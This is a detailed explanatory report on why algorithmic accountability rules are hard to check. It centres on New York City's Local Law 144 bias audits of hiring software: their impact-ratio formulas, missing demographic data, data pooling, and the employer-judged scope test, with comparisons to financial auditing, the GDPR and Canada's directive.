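# Algorithmic accountability rules that proved hard to audit, and what followed

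## What makes a rule about algorithms checkable

Employers, banks, welfare offices and border agencies use software to help decide who gets an interview, a loan, a benefit or a visa. Since 2018 governments have begun to regulate that software, and many of their rules require the organisation using it to produce a statistical test, an explanation for the person concerned, or a written assessment of likely harm. Lawmakers expected applicants, journalists, regulators and courts to use these documents to hold organisations to account. But these groups often could not tell whether a given organisation had to produce the document, what a proper one would contain, or whether its contents were true.

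A rule is checkable when someone other than the regulated party can obtain enough evidence to establish whether that party complied. Being checkable does not make a rule good. An uncheckable rule may still change behaviour, since some organisations obey out of caution or conviction, but nobody can enforce it with much confidence or learn whether it worked.

### Systems, audits and assessments

An algorithmic decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or helps someone make it. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines such a system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The system need not use artificial intelligence. The accompanying *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes résumé-screening tools and programs that estimate the probability of fraud.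 It excludes spam filters. It also excludes a program that rejects applicants under 18 where a regulation already sets that age, because such a program involves no judgment.

An audit compares what a system or an organisation does with a stated expectation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sorts audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires examines it. In a third-party audit, the examiner is at least ostensibly independent of both. Journalists and academics who probe a system without its owner's help have exposed some of the best-known cases of algorithmic bias, but by convention their work does not count as an audit.

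*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by Lam, Davidovic and four colleagues at the auditing firm BABL AI, adds the condition that an audit must end in a finding, such as pass or fail, that other people can act on. This separates an audit from an impact assessment, in which the developer or user of a system records its expected harms and safeguards, usually before use. An impact assessment typically ends in a list of risks ranked by priority.

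Auditor independence is harder to define. Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the organisation under audit or, where that organisation pays the fee, if it works under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Raji and colleagues show why those safeguards matter, warning that a company that picks and pays its auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces little follow-up may in effect be auditing itself. They cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them than when the inspected firm did, and evidence that car owners who may choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one.

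### Three families of rule

New York City was the first jurisdiction to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which it defines as software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. An employer may use an AEDT only if an independent auditor has statistically tested it for bias within the past year and information about the result is public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement, according to its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. *Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study with 16 people who work in or around these audits, reconstructs the hope behind the law. Jobseekers would use the published results to decide where to apply, the threat to their reputations would push employers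 and software vendors towards fairer tools, and a paying market for auditors would spread good practice.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, instead makes the affected individual the first person to check the organisation. People subject to certain decisions made by a computer alone can demand meaningful information about the logic involved, an entitlement that lawyers and campaigners came to call the right to an explanation. Its supporters hoped that someone refused credit by a program could learn why, spot a mistake and contest the refusal. However, that person can usually see only their own case.

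Canada chose mandatory impact assessments for its own federal departments. Its directive took effect in April 2019 and covers systems that departments developed or bought after April 2020, according to the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Before a department puts a system into use, the department itself must answer a questionnaire about the risks and publish the results. The government wanted officials to think about harm while they could still change the design, and automated decisions to follow existing principles of administrative law, such as procedural fairness.

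### Five questions, and how company accounts answer them

Lam and colleagues have a test for the criteria in an audit that carries over to legal rules in general. A criterion has to let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion on whether the organisation satisfies it, using evidence the auditor can obtain in the course of the work. "The system must be fair" fails on both counts. For a whole rule, the test breaks down into five questions:

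1. Whom does the rule cover?
2. What standard applies?
3. What evidence exists?
4. Who checks it?
5. What happens on failure?

The list has a forerunner in administrative law. Mashaw (2005), in *Structuring a "Dense Complexity"*, argued that complaints about unaccountable officials stay vague until the critic specifies who is accountable, to whom, about what, through what processes, by what standards and with what effects. Mashaw treats gathering and testing facts as part of the process. Evidence is a separate question here because a person turned down by an algorithm normally sees only the decision.

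Financial auditing is the obvious example to test the questions on, since it is old, large and familiar. It grew in the nineteenth century as capital began to cross borders on a new scale, much of it to build American railroads, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts. *Auditing of AI* (2024) traces the modern audit to shareholders' need to hold the professional managers of large industrial companies to account. The examples below come from Britain and the United States, whose systems differ in detail.

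A rule is easier to check when the regulator has a complete list of what it covers. British companies are formed by registering with Companies House, so it knows which companies exist and can see when one fails to file. Most places have no such list of algorithms, and Raji and colleagues observe that organisations rarely disclose their use of algorithms openly, which makes it hard even to find something to audit.

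Accounting standards define what counts as a debt or as revenue, so two accountants working from the same books should arrive at similar figures. The standard for corporate reporting on climate change was looser. Research from 2012 that Raji and colleagues cite found that, despite guidance from the US securities regulator, some companies disclosed nothing, others used boilerplate and others gave hard numbers on emissions. An auditor would have had trouble faulting any of them. For algorithms, Raji and colleagues suggest replacing the question "Is there bias?" with a more specific one, such as whether an advertising platform violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, the US law against discrimination in housing.

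Records have to exist before anyone asks for them. British companies must keep records that show their financial position and allow them to prepare compliant accounts (*Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, 2006). Officers who default on that duty commit an offence. Evidence held by a third party is better still, and can make self-assessment workable. Raji and colleagues point to the US tax system, which relies on people to declare their own income. People are far more likely to declare it properly when their bank or employer has already reported it to the authorities.

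Finance has a less tidy way of choosing who checks than its reputation suggests. The audited company selects and pays its auditor, which is the arrangement that research on independence warns against. Other rules compensate for this. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 American audit schemes, from organic labelling to nursing homes, and found that whenever the audited party chooses and pays a third-party auditor, the scheme requires that auditor to have some accreditation. Finance also has a body that inspects the auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many observers blame Andersen's fear of losing the client for accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion. One later study found that auditors the board could inspect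 did better work than those it could not.

The last factor is the consequences of breaking the rule. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, if a company files its accounts late, every director commits an offence unless they can prove they took all reasonable steps to file on time. Prosecutors use this provision. The law firm KANGS, citing Companies House data, reports that courts summoned 2,718 directors in the year to March 2024 and convicted 1,157 of them. These cases are easy to bring because the prosecution only has to show that a known company did not file a document by a known date.

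If any one of the five answers is missing, the other four lose most of their value. A strict standard does little good if nobody knows which companies it binds, and a licensed auditor without access to the books can only repeat what the managers claim. Even with all five in place, the system sometimes fails. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as cases where auditors relied too heavily on a large client. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom *Auditing of AI* discusses, went further and called financial auditing a "ritual of verification". The example of finance therefore can't guarantee that a checking system will work, but it shows which parts the system needs and how much law it takes to supply them.

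AI auditing has few of those pieces so far. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents it reviewed gave the auditor no explicit role, and about two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals. It concludes that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal auditing.

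### Broken, badly aimed, or impossible to check

When a rule about algorithms disappoints, critics tend to say that companies are breaking it, and sometimes they are. The British directors who filed no accounts broke a rule, and everyone involved could see that they had. The remedy for that kind of breach is enforcement, through more inspectors, larger fines and quicker prosecutions.

A rule can also fail even when everyone obeys it, because it measures the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues mention research which found that the compliance notices restaurants display were a poor guide to food safety, and that they drew inspectors into arguments about the notices' accuracy and away from the kitchens. They also describe how the US government's standards institute regularly tested face-recognition software for years without comparing error rates between demographic groups, and so missed that the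 software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of forensic DNA software, uses the term "audit washing" for audits that lend credibility to a system that does not deserve it, and notes research suggesting that a New York bias audit can satisfy the law and still be an incomplete test of bias. Fixing such a rule requires changing what it measures, since fines don't help when nobody has broken the law.

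With some rules, outsiders cannot establish who is complying. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York employers, gave this condition its name. An employer with no bias audit on its website might have no automated employment decision tool (AEDT), might have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or might be breaking the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. The study stresses that the term describes what the public knows. Each employer either complies or does not, but researchers could count only those that visibly complied, not those that broke the law. The city let employers judge whether the law applied to them, which the study acknowledges is common in regulation. This becomes a problem when no one else has the facts to review that judgment. Neither a better statistical test nor more inspectors would solve it, unless the inspectors also had the power to obtain those facts.

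A lawmaker who wants a rule that outsiders can check will be drawn to whatever is easy to count, which may have little to do with the harm. Raji and colleagues report that critics have made a similar complaint about internal audits at Twitter, Facebook and the hiring-software company HireVue, saying the audits focused on measurable fairness and neglected privacy, misinformation or whether the product works. A looser rule may address the harm more directly but leave outsiders with nothing to test. Either choice can be right in some cases, but a legislature should know which weakness it is accepting.

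Suppose a city orders landlords to publish a yearly error rate for any screening software on which they "mainly rely" to choose tenants. Dana applies for a flat and is turned down. She suspects a bad score, but finds no error rate on the landlord's website. When she asks, the building manager says he looks at the score but goes by his overall impression of the applicant. He keeps no notes. The city's housing office can't tell Dana whether her landlord has broken the ordinance, because it has no list of landlords who buy scores and no power to ask the vendor for one. The manager may not know either, since he has never tried to work out how much the score sways him. If the city had covered every landlord who buys a score and made vendors file their customer lists with the housing office, the missing error rate would have been proof of a breach.

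## How New York's bias audit is calculated and what it leaves out

Some New York employers accept that Local Law 144 covers their software and publish the bias audit it requires. These audits list counts of applicants, percentages and ratios, and readers can check most of the arithmetic with a calculator. It is much harder to tell from an audit whether the software disadvantages anyone, because the rules give the auditor a wide choice of data and leave out applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded. For software that scores candidates, the audit also doesn't measure who got an interview.

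### From applicant records to published ratios

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) contains both the statute and the rules under it. The statute has no formulas. It requires "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that tests the tool for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group. DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, supplied the formulas later, after two drafts and two public hearings.

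The auditor begins with records of how the tool treated real applicants, which the rules call historical data. These records can come from the employer publishing the audit, from other employers using the same tool, or from both. An employer may rely on other employers' records only if it has provided its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead, which the rules define as any data that is not historical. DCWP has set no threshold for statistical significance and leaves that judgment to the auditor.

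The auditor then groups the applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The categories come from the EEO-1, a form on which US employers report the make-up of their workforce to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The city's worked examples have two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and fourteen combinations, so an audit of one tool produces 23 ratios. Some applicants don't state their sex or race. DCWP's guidance forbids auditors to infer this information, so the auditor leaves these applicants out of the calculation and reports how many there were.

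For each group the auditor works out a rate. If the tool picks people to move forward, or sorts them into classes, this is the selection rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, which depends on the median, the score that divides the whole sample into an upper and a lower half. The last step is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the one that did best:

- Selection rate = members of the group who advance ÷ members of the group who applied
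- Scoring rate = members of the group who score above the median ÷ members of the group with a score
- Impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so the ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

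The auditor may skip the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the omission and still give that category's numbers and rate. Before using the tool, the employer posts or links to a summary in the jobs section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in each category, the number left out, and the rates and ratios. The employer must also state when it began using the tool, but does not have to publish the full audit.

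### No result counts as a failure

The law sets no minimum ratio. It takes the ratio from federal guidelines of 1978 but omits their four-fifths rule, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group as evidence of adverse impact. The EEOC has called this "merely a rule of thumb", and it is not the legal test for discrimination. DCWP's guidance of June 2023 confirms that the law requires no particular action whatever the result, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met its audit duty as fully as one that publishes 1.0. Other laws against discrimination still apply to both employers.

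In one of the city's own worked examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The Asian women's ratio is 0.33. The rules present this as an example of a proper audit, without further comment. Lam and colleagues argue that an audit has to end in a finding that other people can act on. By that standard, New York's bias audit is a measurement that the employer has to publish, not an audit.

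But a strict pass mark of 0.8 would fail plenty of tools by chance, because each tool has 23 ratios, many of them for small groups. There are only 12 Asian women in that example, three of whom scored above the median. In the city's other example, the tool advances 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had advanced one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

Statisticians deal with this by asking how often a gap of that size would arise by luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, describe the EEOC's standard as requiring both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference. They divide the gap between two groups' selection rates by the typical size of a chance gap, and treat the difference as significant if the result is at least 1.96. In the case above, with 100 men and 100 women, the result is about 1.4, so the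 gap could easily be luck. With 1,000 of each and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.8 but the result is about 4.5. New York doesn't require this test, so a reader who wants it has to calculate it from the published counts.

### What a search for the audits found

The city has no known public collection of bias audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) set out to build one for *Auditing the Audits*, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on it. They read careers pages, job advertisements and privacy policies, ran keyword searches and compared lists with other researchers. They also searched auditors' websites, where one audit often led them to several more.

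They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. Many reports covered several tools or jobs, and the team counted 116 audits in total. Three firms produced over half the reports: Holistic AI (20%), DCI Consulting Group (20%) and BABL AI (16%). Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit the team could find, although over 98% of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Because of null compliance, this gap does not measure how many employers broke the law.

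Even audits the team had found could disappear, because employers and auditors often posted the new year's audit at the same web address as the old one. The rules allow this, since they require only the summary of the most recent audit. The team began saving permanent copies, but one report disappeared before they had preserved it properly, and they had to drop it from the data. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a successor from 2024. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

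At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. *Null Compliance* had earlier reported that 96% of the 386 ratios it collected were above 0.8, and the two results are compatible. If 4% of ratios fell below 0.8 independently of one another, about 61% of audits with 23 ratios would include at least one. The comparison is rough, because ratios within an audit are not independent and many audits report fewer than 23, but it shows that a single low ratio may mean little. Gerchick and colleagues also examined each audit's breakdowns by sex, by race and by both combined, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of these breakdowns. None of the breakdowns with a low ratio was by sex alone. In 41% of them, a group of non-White applicants had a rate below four-fifths of a White group's, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

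In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. The city's formula cannot produce such a ratio, because it divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Some auditors had used a different comparison group. Most of these audits were DCI's work on HireVue tools, where the way DCI combined its data sometimes produced a comparison group other than the one with the highest rate. Another audit appeared to choose its comparison group only from groups with more than 2% of the applicants. Using a comparison group with a lower rate raises the published ratios. If the highest rate is 0.6 but the auditor compares everyone with a group at 0.5, a third group at 0.45 has a published ratio of 0.9 instead of the 0.75 given by the official formula.

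In 86% of the audits, the team also could not find the date the employer began using the tool, though the law requires it. They could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, but the law does not require that information. The auditor's name was missing in 3.4%. The team excluded two tools that flag applicants for plagiarism or suspicious images, because being selected by those tools counts against an applicant and the ratio has to be read in reverse.

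Without an official verdict, some vendors and auditors issued their own. One dashboard, which used only test data, coloured every result green for "clear". One auditor gave tools a "pass" even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit by this auditor that recorded a fail. A jobseeker could reasonably mistake these labels for official results.

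### The median is not the employer's cut-off

Apart from ties, half of all applicants score above the median, but employers rarely interview that many. If the tool favours one group near the top of the range, where employers choose whom to interview, the audit can miss it completely.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a scored test. Fifty men and 50 women score above the median, and the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers.

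| | Men (of 100) | Women (of 100) | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Get an interview | 16 | 4 | 0.25 |

The audit reports only the first row. Both rows are correct. They differ because 46 of the 50 women in the upper half scored just too low for the top 20. A woman who read the audit before applying would conclude that the test treated men and women equally, even though a man was four times as likely to get an interview.

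Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made this criticism in *Local Law 144*, before enforcement began. They worked at Holistic AI, which later calculated the measure for clients. In one of their theoretical examples, two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average, 50, and standard deviations of 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the audit's ratio is 1. At a cut-off of 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second pass, which is a ratio of 0.2. At a cut-off of 40, the advantage reverses, and 95% of the first group and 76% of the second pass. Comparing the groups' average or median scores would not reveal either gap.

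They also had data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that used ten scoring models and passed anyone with a score above 50 out of 100. This let them compare the ratio at the median with the ratio at the company's cut-off. Checking sex and ethnicity for each model gave 20 comparisons, and in four of them one ratio fell below 0.8 for some group while the other did not. In three of the four, the ratio was below 0.8 only at the cut-off. One of these three involved applicants of two or more ethnicities, whose ratio was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In another, the ratios were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.79. In the fourth case, the ratio for Asian applicants was just under 0.8 (0.80 when rounded) at the median but 0.91 at the cut-off.

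The two measures agreed in 16 of 20 comparisons, which is reasonably good. But this company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale, where Filippi and colleagues had not expected much difference. The measures could diverge far more at an employer that interviews only the top tenth, though one company's data cannot show how often they do.

The median improved on DCWP's first proposal, which divided one group's average score by another's. That ratio depends on the scale. Averages of 40 and 50 give a ratio of 0.8, but if the vendor adds 50 points to everyone's score, the averages become 90 and 100 and the ratio rises to 0.9, even though the ranking is the same. Adding points does not change the share of each group above the median. Filippi and colleagues found that the ratio of averages almost never flagged a problem, even in clear cases.

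They suggest looking at every possible cut-off. If *r*(*p*) is a group's impact ratio when the employer rejects the lowest-scoring share *p* of all applicants, New York's audit reports only *r*(0.5). Their first alternative is the average of *r*(*p*) as *p* runs from 0 to 1. The second is the share of cut-offs at which *r*(*p*) is at least 0.8. Either can give more weight to the cut-offs employers are likely to use. For the applicants of two or more ethnicities, the unweighted average was 0.83, which would have passed a limit of 0.8, but only 65% of cut-offs met the four-fifths rule. The unweighted average can therefore miss the same problem as the median.

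Filippi and colleagues agree that if the employer has a fixed cut-off, the auditor should use it. But many employers may share one audit of a vendor's tool and set different cut-offs, or none. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the full range of scores, which would let readers look up the disparity at the cut-off that concerns them, if they know it. Auditors could already do this, because New York's rules set only minimum requirements.

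### Applicants with no recorded group

In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Several audits had more people with missing data than with complete data. The auditor has to report the number of people with missing data but not how they fared, and a modest number of them can make an impact ratio almost meaningless.

Take a group with 100 known members, of whom 40 advance. The best group's rate is 0.5, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.8. Another 60 applicants have no recorded group. Gerchick and colleagues work out the extremes by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question, and that either none or all of them advanced. If *n* is the number of known members, *s* the number of those who advance and *x* the number of unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between

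*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

Here the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 ÷ 160 = 0.25 to 100 ÷ 160 = 0.625. Dividing by the best group's rate of 0.5 gives a ratio between 0.5 and 1.25. At the low end, the tool advances members of this group half as often as members of the best group. At the high end, this group has the higher rate, and the supposed best group has the worse ratio, 0.8.

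The city's own example audit has the same weakness. It reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants and notes that the tool assessed another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. The same calculation puts that ratio between 0.51 and 1.27.

Across the published audits with enough data for the calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This figure is deliberately extreme, because the unknown applicants in an audit are very unlikely all to belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, if half of the 60 belonged to the group, its ratio would lie between 0.62 and 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues doubt this assumption too, because research on how employers collect such data suggests that people with missing data differ from the rest. Both percentages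 count ratios that could be below 0.8, so neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased, but the gap between them shows how much depends on people the audit leaves out.

Auditors could easily reduce the uncertainty by publishing how many of the unknown applicants advanced, since the tool has already scored or selected them. If 27 of the 60 advanced, the worst case is that the group contains all 33 who failed and none of the 27, and the best case is the reverse. The range then shrinks from 0.5–1.25 to 0.60–1.06. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish both the rate at which unknown applicants advanced and the resulting range.

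Auditors frequently used the 2% exception to leave out ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander, American Indian and Alaska Native applicants. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, want the city to abolish the exception. They work at Eticas.ai, a company that sells software for these audits, and point out that the exception removes groups the law should protect. It also affects larger groups when they are split by sex. About 3.4% of New Yorkers in their census table are of two or more races, but the men and the women are each under 2%. Abolishing the exception would achieve less than they hope. When a category has only a handful of applicants, a few missing records can change the ratio to almost any value, as Gerchick and colleagues found for these groups. Using several years of data would help more than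 reporting another unreliable ratio.

The audit leaves out some kinds of discrimination altogether. The research institute Data & Society, in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, argued that the federal categories of sex and race should be "a floor, not a ceiling". Gerchick and colleagues list disability, pregnancy and age among the characteristics left out, and report that nearly every audit covered only the required categories.

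### Whose applicants, and which jobs

The audit on an employer's website may include data on hardly any of that employer's own applicants. An employer that has used the tool must contribute its records to a pooled audit, but there is no minimum share, and one that has never used the tool contributes nothing. The employers in the pool need not be hiring for similar jobs.

Pooling employers' data can cancel out opposite biases. If one employer advances 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another advances 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women, each has a ratio of 0.67 for the less successful sex, but their combined data gives a ratio of 1.

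Bommasani and colleagues found a real case of overall ratios masking adverse impact in individual positions. They studied records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games, covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and every other group's ratio was also above 0.8. But under federal guidelines, discrimination is assessed job by job. By that method, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and these positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the rate of the most-recommended group, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

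This is stronger evidence than the gaps in the New York audits, because the researchers had the individual records. They also counted a position only if the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. The applicants came from many countries and about 60% had no recorded race, so the percentages may not hold for New York. But the mechanism does not depend on location, and DCWP's guidance does not require ratios for individual positions. One of the city's worked examples shows a vendor pooling the records of several employers.

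Pooling probably also explains a pattern that Gerchick and colleagues call silent duplicates. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted DCI audits of HireVue tools that contained some identical figures. This may be lawful, but the reports did not make clear when or why it happened, and readers could not tell how much of any result came from the company that posted it.

Audits that use test data may not measure how the tool treats applicants. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data; the researchers could not tell which the remaining 9% used. One auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. Random numbers contain no information about how the tool scores anyone, and if they are generated without regard to group, every group will tend towards the same result. Another set of test data produced equal selection rates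 for every group. The summary must describe how the auditor obtained the test data, but DCWP has set no requirements for the data themselves, saying it wanted to allow flexibility in a fast-moving field. An employer that never asks applicants for their race or sex can qualify to use test data, so the rules give employers a reason not to collect the data that a proper audit needs.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would require audits to use data from the past 12 months and from hiring relevant to New York. They noticed that the population mix in some audits did not resemble the city's. They also point out that auditors depend on the audited company for their data, a problem that better data rules would not solve. An outsider can check that 40 divided by 100 is 0.4, but not that 100 people applied. They propose that regulators pick a small percentage of audits at random and run the systems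 themselves, alongside the developers and auditors. Of the proposed remedies, this one comes closest to making the published numbers checkable.

### The case for the ratio

Still, the impact ratio is easy to understand and needs very little information. An auditor can calculate it from each applicant's group and result, without seeing the software's code or knowing who would have done the job well. Nobody observes how rejected applicants would have performed, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, for all their criticisms, accept this as a good reason for the city's choice. The calculation is also cheap to automate, and they say their software costs a fraction of a manual audit. Because US employers have compared selection rates for decades, lawyers and personnel departments elsewhere can understand a New York figure. Even the median can be defended on practical grounds, because it gives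 a vendor one figure to publish for customers who set different cut-offs.

Most of the changes researchers propose would keep the ratio. Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, and only one, on pooling and cut-offs, would change how auditors measure disparities among applicants whose group is known. Three would create a central repository for audits, preserve old ones and set a standard machine-readable format. Others would have auditors cover more groups, get more access to the software, analyse missing data and follow published guidelines when they give a verdict. Employers would have to disclose who is responsible for acting on the results, and the regulator would enforce clear duties. The researchers expect that all ten together would probably not be enough.

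Even a well-conducted audit would not show what caused a difference in outcomes or whether the tool identifies good workers, because the ratio only compares outcomes. A program that picked candidates by lottery would score close to 1. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of hiring and other decisions by AI agents, checks for one possible cause by changing only the name on an otherwise identical profile. If the decision changes too, the name caused it. The ratio also doesn't cover the rest of the hiring process. If a group has a ratio of 0.85 at the software stage and 0.85 again at the interview stage, measured against the same comparison group, its ratio over both stages is 0.72, but the bias audit would report only the 0.85 from the software stage.

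The ratio's link with federal practice, one of its main attractions, is also weakening. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 presidential order put the whole theory of disparate-impact liability under scrutiny. In July 2026 the EEOC voted to publish a proposal to stop collecting workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Morrissette (2026), in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, urged readers to defend the EEO-1 workforce data report before the comment period closed. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by October a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring had reached the White House for review.

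Withdrawing the guidelines would not change New York's formula, because the city wrote it into its own rules. The end of the EEO-1 could matter more, because Local Law 144 requires auditors to test the categories that employers must report under federal rules. If that federal duty disappeared, a literal reading of the law would leave the audit with no required categories. A court might well read the law less literally, and the city could avoid the question by listing the categories in its own law.

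## Who decides that New York's law applies, and who enforces it

Suppose an insurance company in Manhattan buys software that gives each job applicant a score from 1 to 10. Local Law 144 requires a bias audit only if the software is an automated employment decision tool (AEDT), and the company makes that judgment itself. If it decides the software is an AEDT, it has to hire an auditor, obtain data and post the results. Otherwise, it doesn't have to tell anyone, and the city is unlikely to find out unless somebody complains.

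According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, whether New York's law applies depends on where the job is, not where the applicant lives. The law covers part-time and hybrid jobs in the city, as well as fully remote jobs associated with an employer's New York office. It places the duty to comply on the employer, even though most employers rent their software from a vendor. *Auditing Work* attributes this rule mainly to the limits of a city's jurisdiction, since few vendors are likely to be legally based in New York.

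### What counts as substantial help

Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023* quotes the law as covering software that issues "a score, classification, or recommendation" and that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". A recruiter who glances at a score before deciding gets some help from it, so the harder part of deciding whether the law applies is judging how much help is substantial.

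The city's consumer and worker protection department, DCWP, first answered that in September 2022, in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022). It published a second draft that December, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), and adopted the final version in April 2023. Under the final rule, software meets the test only if the employer does one of three things:

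- relies on the software's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion; or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

The first draft was slightly broader because its third case covered software that an employer used to "overrule or modify" a conclusion, and the final rule has only "overrule". If a manager ranks a candidate second after the interviews and moves her down to fifth on seeing a low score, the software has modified his conclusion, but a lawyer could argue that it hasn't overruled it.

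The final rule broadened the technical half of the definition. Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* notes that it dropped a requirement that developers refine the software through cross-validation or with separate training and testing data, so more programs qualify as machine learning or statistical modelling. *Auditing Work* points out that a scoring formula still falls outside the definition if a person sets its weights by hand, even if they do so in order to discriminate. The broader technical test also makes little difference to an employer that can say the software doesn't weigh enough in its decisions for the law to apply.

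*Auditing Work* analysed 46 public comments on the second draft of the rules. Vendors and hiring platforms generally called the law too broad, and industry commenters wanted to keep the "substantially assist" test. Civil society groups often asked the city to remove it, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. People interviewed for the study who knew how the law had been drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. The study calls the phrase "substantially assist" a last-minute addition, but it is in the 2021 statute, and the narrow three-part definition was already in the first draft of the rules. The January 2023 comments therefore cannot have produced the definition, though they may have helped to preserve it. Earlier lobbying may have had more effect.

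Law firms quickly told their clients what the definition meant. Proskauer, writing about the first draft, advised that the law probably did not cover a tool whose output was neither the only factor nor the most significant one. Gibson Dunn (2023) similarly read the final rule as appearing to let employers use a tool without an audit in any situation outside the three cases.

The insurer can therefore avoid the audit by giving the software, the interview and the applicant's work history equal weight. Consumer Reports' *New Research* has a similar example, in which an employer uses AI to analyse a candidate's voice and body language alongside a couple of equally important factors. But factors with equal weight do not always have equal influence. Suppose the insurer marks each factor out of 10 and adds up the marks:

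| | Software | Interview | Work history | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 9 | 7 | 7 | 23 |
| Applicant B | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

Applicant B did better on both factors that people marked, but A gets the job because of the software's mark. If the interviewers give nearly everyone a 7 or an 8 while the software's marks span the whole scale, the software will determine most of the insurer's decisions. The insurer can still truthfully say that it gives the software no more weight than anything else. To show the software's actual influence, an outsider would need every candidate's marks, and many employers may never assign marks or weights. Consumer Reports observes that it isn't clear how anyone would find out if a hiring manager in practice paid most attention to the AI's output.

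Coverage thus depends on how an organisation describes its own decisions. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers can use identical software and have different duties, so a jobseeker may find an audit at one and have no right to one at the other. The study also concedes that the rule gives employers a reason to rely less on software. An employer that really treats a score as a minor factor probably exposes applicants to less risk from it, but is hard to distinguish from one that has merely written a policy saying so.

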